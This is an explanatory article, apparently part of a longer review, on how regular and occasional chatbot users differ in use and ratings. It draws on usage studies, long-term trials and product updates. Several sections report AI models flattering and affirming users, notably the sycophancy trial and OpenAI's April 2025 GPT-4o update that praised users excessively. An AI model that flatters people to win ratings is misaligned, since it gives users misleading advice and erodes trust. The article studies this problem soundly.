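Chatterji and colleagues followed groups of ChatGPT users by sign-up date and report that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Each new group had a somewhat higher share than the one before, but most of the increase came from changes within the groups. Among the earliest users, the share rose at almost the same rate as it did overall. New users therefore account for much less of the trend on ChatGPT than on Copilot.

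ChatGPT's users also moved toward personal use as their tenure grew, although on Claude, people with longer tenure had fewer personal conversations. Both patterns can occur in the same product. Suppose early adopters start with 30% personal use and reach 38% after a year, when newcomers are starting at 44%. The early adopters' personal use has risen, but a snapshot comparing them with the newcomers would make it look as if personal use falls with experience.

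A sign-up group's share of personal messages can rise even if no member changes what they use ChatGPT for. Members who mostly chat about personal matters may start sending more messages, or people who used ChatGPT for work may leave or move to company accounts, which the study didn't cover. The timing of the growth in use also suggests that practice was not the only cause. The earliest group's total use declined somewhat in 2023 and began growing again only in late 2024. Better models seem a more natural explanation for the late recovery than slow learning, although Chatterji and colleagues think that both contributed to the growth.

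On present evidence, regular users differ from occasional ones mainly because they were different to begin with. Learning seems to play a smaller part, with modest gains over months and perhaps a quick adjustment in the first few conversations. This conclusion is strongest for Copilot in 2024, which people used mainly to look things up, so they may have had little to learn. Practice could matter more with a tool that carries out long tasks. About 35% of conversations on Claude's consumer site concern computing and mathematics, so learning might explain more of the gap Anthropic found than the Copilot results suggest. To find out, Anthropic would have to follow the same people, including those who stop using Claude.

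### What public chat data represent

Most outside researchers can't see a company's logs and rely on public collections such as WildChat. WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, if they agreed to share their conversations. Researchers have since used the collection to study user behaviour, train models and build tests of model quality, so if its users are unusual, all of this work is affected.

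Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. If P and Q are the two sets and M is their average, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ p log(p/m) + ½ × Σ q log(q/m)

Here p, q and m are the shares of one category in P, Q and M, and each sum runs over all categories. The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they have no category in common. For example, if one group's conversations are 60% look-ups and 40% writing, and another group's are 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.12.

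| WildChat compared with | Divergence in purpose | Divergence in subject |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot users active on 1–10 days | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Copilot users active on 26 or more days | 0.26 | 0.19 |

WildChat's users resemble Copilot's regular users more than its occasional ones, though they don't match either group well. Even among people who visited WildChat on only a few days, programming made up 14.5% of conversations and creative writing 21.6%, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for Copilot's occasional users.

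In 39% of WildChat's conversations, the first 500 characters are identical to those of at least 99 others, which suggests that a program sent them. The most common of these openings is an instruction to play a character in an online game's group chat, and it appears about 200,000 times. Most of this traffic arrived after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out the later data when they compared WildChat with Copilot. They also had to treat each scrambled internet address as one user. This makes WildChat's split between regular and occasional users unreliable, but it doesn't affect the comparison of WildChat as a whole with each Copilot group.

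A developer who trains or tests a model on WildChat may therefore unintentionally give extra weight to the needs of regular users. A public site where visitors vote between models could have a similar problem if a few people cast many of the votes. Some of the research described above also depends on WildChat. The finding that phrasing settles within a few conversations comes from WildChat users, who may form habits differently from people who have never heard of Hugging Face. Hicke and Tomlinson checked their completion labels on WildChat conversations, so the reliability of those labels for Copilot's occasional users is unknown. Chatterji and colleagues also used WildChat to test how well their language models sorted messages by topic.

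### From usage to feedback

Neither Hicke and Tomlinson nor Anthropic measured whether regular and occasional users would rate the same answer differently. Usage logs are poorly suited to this question, because people who ask different things receive different answers. But different tasks can lead to different feedback on their own.

On ChatGPT, user satisfaction varied widely by topic. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to classify interactions as good or bad based on users' replies. Leaving out those it couldn't classify, the ratio of good to bad interactions was highest, at more than seven to one, when people were chatting, reflecting on their lives or playing games. It was 2.7 for technical help and lowest, at 1.7, for images and other media. A group that asks for more technical help will therefore seem less satisfied even if its members judge each answer as everyone else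 would.

This effect is probably small if the groups differ only as much as they did on Copilot. There, about 15% of conversations would have to change subject for the groups to match. If all of these moved from the best-rated topic to the worst-rated one, the share of good interactions would fall by less than 4 percentage points. A 30-point gap in approval, like the one for the invented chatbot, would need another explanation. Regular users might bring harder problems within each subject or want different things from an answer.

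Copilot's logs could help narrow this down. Hicke and Tomlinson mentioned explicit positive or negative user feedback in their instructions to their language model, but they report no results on it. Comparing that feedback between regular and occasional users who had the same kind of task would remove much of the effect of subject matter. The two groups would still be reacting to different answers, so a direct test of their tastes would have to show both groups the same answers.

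## Experiments that follow the same people over time

Usage logs can't show whether using a chatbot changes what somebody thinks of it, because people decide for themselves how often to use it and when to stop. In an experiment, researchers can instead assign people at random to different versions of a chatbot, ask everyone to use theirs on the same schedule, and collect a rating after each session. Because the assignment is random, if one group's ratings fall while another's rise, the likely cause is the version each group has been using.

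### Why one group is not enough

In a 2021 study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, 118 people had seven conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. According to Tilburg University, where both researchers worked, the participants were mostly students, and Mitsuku had won a prize for the best social chatbot four times. Social attraction to the chatbot, intimacy, and the quality of the interaction all fell from one conversation to the next.

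This looks like habituation, but the study had no control group, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. The participants may have grown used to Mitsuku's charm, discovered how little it could do, or simply become bored with the questionnaire. In their own trial, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. They found no overall difference in the participants' social health. Word games are a sensible comparison for that question, but to learn how opinions of a chatbot's manner develop, researchers need to compare two versions of the chatbot:

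effect of exposure on the gap = (last rating of A − first rating of A) − (last rating of B − first rating of B)

Boredom with the questionnaire, the time of year and news about AI should affect both groups about equally, so they cancel out.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial of this kind, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited a sample of 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom that matched the census on age, gender and race. Each participant talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks to a chatbot whose level of warmth stayed the same. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

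The chatbot ran on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model. Like other language models, it represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a steering vector, a further list of numbers that makes the model's answers warmer when they add it to the activations and more formal when they subtract it:

adjusted activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the vector and λ sets its strength. The trial used five values of λ, from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. At positive values, which the researchers call relationship-seeking, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At negative values, which they call relationship-avoiding, it was cold and formal. Steering with a vector is more complicated than giving the chatbot a written instruction to be warm, but it is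 harder for users to undo. In simulated tests, the steered model kept its manner when a user asked it to change, while models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones for being engaging. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19.

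At that rate, an 11-point gap would take about 31 sessions to close, or just over six weeks of weekday use. The trial ended before then, and the researchers modeled the change in ratings as a straight line. If people get used to warmth quickly at first and more slowly later, the gap might level off before it reaches zero.

Habituation explains only part of the change. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, ratings of the warm versions fell by about 3.2 points and ratings of the cold ones rose by about 3.6, so slightly more than half of the narrowing between them came from people growing to like the cold versions more. General boredom can't explain that rise, because it would have lowered both sets of ratings.

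A change in how people used the scale is harder to rule out. Each participant knew only one version, and may at first have judged it against other chatbots they had used. As they got used to its manner, they may have rated it closer to the middle, even if they enjoyed it as much as before. But the ratings of emotional and political conversations don't fit this explanation well. Emotional conversations were initially rated 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, and this lead shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate, it would have disappeared by about session 13, and emotional conversations would have been rated slightly lower than political ones by the end. If people had only been adjusting to what was normal, the two ratings should have converged without crossing.

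By contrast, people found warm and cold versions about equally helpful on average over the month, and this did not change significantly with time. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that people get used to what is pleasant about a chatbot but judge its usefulness consistently. That is plausible, but the versions differed little in helpfulness to begin with, so there was little gap to narrow. The gap between emotional and political conversations did change. Emotional ones were 4.3 points less helpful on average and fell another 0.28 points behind each session, so the difference must have grown from under 2 points to about 7.

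The trial suggests that first impressions exaggerate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later. The warm versions were still ahead after twenty sessions, so a developer who wanted an engaging chatbot would have chosen a warm one on either the first day or the last. But a developer judging by the first day would have expected nearly three times the benefit that remained by the end. The best-liked version was moderately warm (λ = 0.5) rather than the warmest.

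### Less engaging but harder to give up

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the desire to continue it. The two normally go together, but research on addiction has found that people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less. To measure attachment, the researchers asked participants each week whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher than users of the cold ones. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster in the warmer ones. The rise came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the ending more than steadily growing attachment.

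Warm versions also made people feel better understood, by about 10 points, but this feeling faded over the month, especially with warmer versions. When the study ended, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and didn't change their pay, yet 44% did it. Their odds of doing so were twice as high as those of people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. They also found no significant difference in goodbyes between the warm and cold versions on average, partly because many people said goodbye even to the coldest one.

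People who had used warm versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 after the researchers adjusted for their earlier interest. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. This is good evidence that repeated exposure can increase demand for companionship from AI systems in general, though participants were not asking for the same chatbot back.

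Individual participants varied a good deal around these averages. Across all versions, about 59% liked their chatbot more as the month went on. Another 23% liked it less but grew sadder about their conversations ending, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person showed this pattern. These categories depend only on whether a person's fitted scores rose or fell, so someone whose scores barely changed could still be placed in the dependency group.

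If the same thing happens outside the trial, a developer could draw opposite conclusions from the same people's return visits and ratings. Someone may keep coming back to a companion chatbot while finding it less engaging each time. The researchers couldn't test this directly because they were paying everyone to come back.

### Three weeks of agreement

A later experiment suggests that some pleasing qualities don't fade. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied sycophancy, which they define as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning. They recruited 1,400 American adults who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and included 1,364 of them in the analysis. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. All three chatbots used the same version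 of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone.

People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that agreement could do some harm. They cleared the chatbot's memory after each conversation, but users of the sycophantic chatbot still felt increasingly well understood by it. These users felt better understood than the neutral group from the beginning, and their scores rose faster. Other ratings after each session, including mood and certainty, stayed level or fell slightly. Users rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one throughout.

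By the end of the experiment, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale, a difference that appeared early and persisted. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent no less time with other people.

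The rise in feeling understood seems to contradict Kirk and colleagues, whose participants felt less understood over the weeks. The difference between warmth and agreement can't fully explain this, because the steering vector that made Llama warmer also made it more sycophantic. The two trials also used different models and measures. Kirk and colleagues asked participants once a week whether they felt understood and combined the answer with feelings of connection, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every session. The topics differed too, since half of the British participants discussed government policy, where feeling understood may matter less. Without a trial that varies these factors separately, it is premature to assume that users will tire of a sycophantic chatbot as they seem to tire of a chatty one.

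Ibrahim and colleagues asked another 500 people to try all three styles for three turns each and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Their choice was a first impression, since all three chatbots were new to them, but the longer trial gives little reason to expect that twelve sessions would have reversed it.

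### A month of ChatGPT

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial that Shi, Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, and to use text or one of two kinds of voice. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both a chatbot and a human.

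The share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had been talking about:

| Assigned topic | Would choose a chatbot, before | Would choose a chatbot, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
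| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Since every group used ChatGPT, the overall rise could have had an outside cause, such as news coverage that made chatbots seem more acceptable. The differences between topics are stronger evidence that the conversations had an effect, because such coverage should have reached all three groups. Personal conversations, and not just daily use, seem to have made people more willing to confide in a chatbot.

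However, the personal group began 11 points more favourable to chatbots than the impersonal one. If the three groups were of similar size, chance would produce such uneven starting points less than once in 200 trials. Dropout might explain the gap. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, after excluding those who had missed too many sessions or surveys. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot might well have given up sooner when asked to do it every day, which would leave a more favourable personal group. The researchers adjusted for each person's initial preference, and the difference between topics remained. But the adjustment can't fully remove this bias if the people who stayed were also more likely to warm to ChatGPT.

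The trial also differs from Kirk and colleagues' study in that it measured people's preference for confiding in chatbots, not how much participants enjoyed each conversation. That preference can grow even as the conversations become less enjoyable. Shi and colleagues relied on what people said they would choose and did not observe whom they turned to in daily life.

### Separating what people learn from changes in the product

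Kirk and colleagues could keep their chatbot unchanged for a month. A company with a live product usually can't, because it keeps updating the software, and its users' needs also change with the seasons. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't solve this. If a new version's lead falls from ten points in March to five in June, people may have grown tired of the new version, or an update may have helped the old one more.

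Google's search advertising team faced this problem when it wanted to know whether people learn to ignore ads, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe in *Focusing on the Long-term*. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they explain that small changes in the ordinary difference between versions could hide what users had learned. They found it practically impossible to correct for these changes statistically, so they redesigned the experiment.

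Their simplest solution adds a post-period to the end of an A/B test. One group has version A for several months while the other has version B. Then both receive the same version, so any remaining difference must come from what people experienced earlier. The team also gives both groups the same version before the test, to check that they start out alike. The drawback is that nobody learns anything about long-term effects until the test is over.

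The cookie-cookie-day design provides results along the way. It resembles the late-start comparison that Sadeghi and colleagues credit to the same team, but it uses a new group of late starters every day. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a browser, and Google used cookies to stand for users. The design works as follows:

1. Google assigns one group of cookies to version B for the whole study.
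2. It keeps a large pool of other cookies on version A.
3. Each day, it draws a small random group from the pool and shows it version B for that day only.
4. It subtracts the fresh group's result for that day from the long-exposed group's result. The difference is the learned effect.

Suppose a chatbot company used the same design for a warmer version, and people rated its answers out of 100. On day 30 an outage annoys everyone and lowers all ratings by 7 points:

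| | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have had the warm version since day 1 | 70 | 58 | 62 |
| People who have the warm version for that day only | 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Learned effect | 0 | −5 | −8 |

People were steadily tiring of the warm version, but from the first row alone, the company might conclude that they had disliked it for a while and then started to change their minds. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of the outage, because the fresh group lost the same 7 points on day 30.

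Google applied the design to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. People became more willing to click after seeing better ads and less willing after seeing worse ones. Their willingness changed quickly at first and then levelled off, and Hohnhold and colleagues fitted all ten cases reasonably well with exponential curves that shared a single learning rate. If opinions of chatbots follow a similar curve, the straight-line estimate of 31 sessions for warmth is too low, and some of the gap could remain indefinitely.

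The findings led Google to reduce the number of ads on its smartphone search pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited. A short test might have favoured more ads, because people who have not yet learned to ignore them click on the extra ones. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives a similar example. When a search engine's results get worse, people at first search more because they have to try again, but more of them eventually give up on it. A chatbot that needs three attempts to answer a question could look popular for the same reason.

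The design has its own weaknesses. *Pitfalls* lists unstable cookies and survivorship bias among the dangers of long experiments. Somebody who deletes their cookies looks like a new user even though they have seen the new version for weeks. If the people who liked version B least have stopped coming, the long-exposed group will look happier than it should. Google measured changes for whole groups, so its curves can't show whether most people changed a little or a few changed a lot.

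These experiments are also slow, typically taking about three months each, so the team used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from ad quality. The model was based on few studies, and the effects of changes to page design proved much harder to predict than those of changes to the ads. A chatbot's manner may be more like page design than like ads, which would make it risky for developers to replace long trials with predictions.

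### From trial participants to regular users

Trials like the one by Kirk and colleagues put everyone on the schedule of a regular user. Someone who has one conversation a month would need 20 months to reach the twentieth session, which someone who has 20 a month reaches in one. Suppose both start with the same tastes and only the number of sessions matters. After a month, the regular user will find the warm version 4 points more engaging than the cold one, and the occasional user will still find it 11 points more engaging. So exposure alone could create a difference of about 7 points between the groups. But a month's break may restore some of the warm version's appeal, and an occasional user might then never get used to it. The trial can't test this because all its participants followed the same weekday schedule.

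Two of the 2026 experiments provide evidence about differences between people that existed before the study. Before their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people each hold one conversation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. How often people already used AI made no significant difference to their ratings. This is close to a direct test of whether regular and occasional users have different tastes, but the study was too small to settle the question. If half of the participants were frequent users, the comparison would have had a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly as large as the sycophantic chatbot's 0.54 lead on emotional support.

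Shi and colleagues did find that ratings differed by prior preference. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Among people assigned to the AI, those who had preferred it were more satisfied and enjoyed the conversation more than those who had preferred a human. A language model that assessed the transcripts found the AI equally empathetic toward both groups. People who choose to use chatbots often may therefore rate them more generously from the start, and trials that recruit the general public will underrepresent such people.

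Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour plus bonuses, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid about $12 an hour plus $10 for finishing all 12 sessions. These payments kept people who might otherwise have quit, so their falling ratings stayed in the average. Some of them would stop using a real product, so its average ratings might hold steady even if everyone tired of the chatbot as quickly as in the trial. But people who talk to a chatbot because a study requires it may tire of it sooner than people who have something to ask.

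Dropout is a much smaller concern for Kirk and colleagues than for Shi and colleagues. About 91% of participants finished the British trial, and the dropout rate did not depend on the version. Even if those who left had contributed no ratings, their opinion of the warm versions would have had to rise by more than 30 points to offset the decline among everyone else. In the three-week sycophancy trial, 84% of the chatbot users completed every session, again with no significant difference between versions.

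The trials' short duration is the more serious limit. Opinions probably change fastest in the first weeks, so the trials are informative about short A/B tests, such as those OpenAI ran before its GPT-4o update of April 2025. They are much less informative about someone who has used a chatbot every working day for two years. That person passed the twentieth session in the first month and has probably seen the provider replace the model several times since.

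## Product updates on which early ratings and later reactions disagreed

The trials in the last section followed at most a few thousand people for a few weeks. Companies can test updates on far more people, but they rarely publish the results. When they do, it is usually because users objected so strongly to a new version that the company had to explain itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

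OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of adding the model to ChatGPT in May 2024. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI uses several such signals at once, so the outcome depends on how much weight each one has.

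Suppose a frank answer scores 70 on the primary signal and 60 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 60 and 90. With the primary signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, at 69 to 67. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it believes that the changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

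The new model did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions instead of live users, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a version known internally as HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

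OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to talk to each new model before release, and some thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account, reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' doubts against good test results, and it decided to launch because users in the A/B test had responded well.

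OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

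### Why the test and the complaints disagreed

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests habituation, but the people who complained had used the new version for a few days at most. OpenAI has not said how long its A/B test lasted, so we don't know whether the people who complained had more or less exposure to that version than the people who liked it.

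An average can hide a large number of unhappy people. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If 2% of them hated the update, that would be 10 million people, more than enough for a public outcry. In a representative test, the same 2% could lower approval by at most two percentage points.

Thumbs ratings and public complaints also measure different things. A user who presses thumbs-up is judging one answer to their own question, and a compliment may well please them. The compliment means less once they have seen screenshots of ChatGPT praising a stranger's soggy cereal café. A participant in a small test would be much less likely to see the flattering answers that the same version gave other people.

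OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it partly by them, so the test was not an independent check, and a model that had learned to flatter could do well in both training and the test. The online essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that A/B tests can themselves act like training. If a company releases only updates that improve a chosen measure, each release moves the product further toward whatever raises that measure. Choosing once among a few versions shapes a model much less than training it over many steps, but in this case both probably favoured flattery.

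This doesn't show that casual users liked the update and regular users disliked it. OpenAI blamed short-term feedback, which regular users give too, and published no breakdown by how often or how long people had used ChatGPT. Short A/B tests tend to overrepresent regular users, so they probably contributed more than their share to the good result, unless the test ran for a long time or OpenAI corrected for this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's most vocal users, but people can be vocal without using ChatGPT often.

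The expert testers also don't represent long-standing users well. Their job is to design models, and they know OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. A programmer who has used the models daily for two years may also know the earlier versions but not share the testers' reasons for disliking flattery.

### Whether OpenAI changed what it measures

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. In August, it reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not describe those measures or say how much they counted in release decisions, so outsiders can't check whether it kept the promise.

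In the same post, OpenAI said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model released that summer wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

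Return visits cover a longer period than a rating of one answer, but tracking them would not have stopped the April update, because the people who tested HH came back more often. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm chatbots also suggested that visiting often does not necessarily mean growing more satisfied.

OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it committed to treating personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It planned to let interested users try some models early and comment on them. These volunteers would probably be more enthusiastic than the average user, so OpenAI would need to interpret their comments as cautiously as those from any other skewed sample.

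### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview with The Verge, Turley said OpenAI had failed to realise how many power users it had on some of its plans. He still thought a simple product with few choices was right for most people.

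GPT-4o remained available for another six months. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o after some subscribers told it that they needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to other models and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since tried to build some of what they liked into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

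The 0.1% figure is only limited evidence that a small, attached group had been very loud, because free users could not choose GPT-4o (APH Networks, *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault*). In April 2026 OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). If the 0.1% referred to weekly users, about 900,000 people still chose GPT-4o on a given day, or nearly 2% of subscribers. If it referred to people who used ChatGPT that day, the number would be smaller.

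A daily figure also misses most people who used GPT-4o once a week for one particular task. Subscribers had to select the model themselves, and from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation even if they had. Some people who preferred GPT-4o may therefore have stopped using it. Even so, unless the daily figure is a very large undercount, this group was a small minority of subscribers.

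Research also suggests that the protest came from a small group. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, which came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten posts each. The largest wave came around the final retirement. Percentages of posts therefore mostly reflect the views of frequent posters.

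About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. A language model sorted these reasons, with up to two per post:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
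| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11% |

Many of these reasons go beyond how well GPT-4o answered questions. Some people might have objected to a forced change even if they had liked GPT-5. Lai found that 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, though this is a very small group.

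### A small group can notice a real change

Even if the protesters were few, they may have been right that something had changed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking, which OpenAI considered a safety improvement. People who wanted warmth could reasonably see this as a loss. Turley's October message suggests that the problem extended beyond the people who posted under the hashtag, and OpenAI's later work on personality suggests that it took the complaint seriously.

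Protesters called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims with a clinical assessment of successive GPT models and concluded, as its title indicates, that empathy was not what had changed. But an assessment of empathy could miss much of what people noticed, since a model can acknowledge somebody's feelings as well as before while being less chatty or less approving.

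The protesters were probably a small and unusually loud group, but they seem to have noticed a real difference in manner between the models. The evidence is not enough to tell whether GPT-5 was worse for their work. OpenAI could have tested this by showing regular GPT-4o users unlabeled answers from both models to the kinds of requests they usually make. That would have separated their opinion of the answers from their attachment to the GPT-4o name and their anger at losing the choice of model.

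Neither Lai nor Wu knew how often the protesters used ChatGPT or when they had signed up. The protesters' posts often describe long-term use, but that is weaker evidence than usage records. Users protested against too much flattery in April and too little warmth in August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that even the version it restored after the April protest was overly flattering. We don't know whether the same people took part in both protests. A developer who assumed that all vocal users wanted the same thing would have received contradictory advice within four months.

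### Faults in Claude that evaluations missed

Another possibility is that frequent users notice faults before the developer can measure them. In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company did not start investigating until late that month. It found three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

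The earliest bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to that model, but a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The other two bugs appeared in late August and interfered with how Claude chose its next words. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

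Regular users will encounter a rare fault sooner than casual users, even if it occurs at random. The chance of encountering it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the share of requests affected and n is the number of requests a person makes. With q at 0.8%, the chance is 4% after five requests, 55% after 100 and 98% after 500. Regular users would therefore complain more than casual users even if both groups had the same tastes and expectations. They also have more earlier answers to compare a bad one with.

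In the real fault, once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. This concentrated the bad answers on fewer people than random routing would have, which made them easier to notice. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and could finish a test correctly despite them. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates, and some users saw no problem, so the complaints seemed contradictory.

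Something similar happened in spring 2026, when users complained about the quality of Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the problems users saw depended on when they used the tool and which features they relied on.

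| Change | What Anthropic intended | What went wrong | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Clearing old reasoning after an hour's idle time | Cheaper restarts | A bug cleared it repeatedly, so Claude seemed forgetful | 26 March to 10 April |
| Word limits on replies | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell | 16 to 20 April |

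The bug of 26 March affected only people who returned to a session after more than an hour away. People who work on one project all day naturally do this, but someone who asks a single question and closes the window would never encounter the bug. Anthropic's staff initially failed to reproduce it, partly because an internal experiment and a change in how the software displayed reasoning hid it. The company has since promised that more staff will use the exact version customers have.

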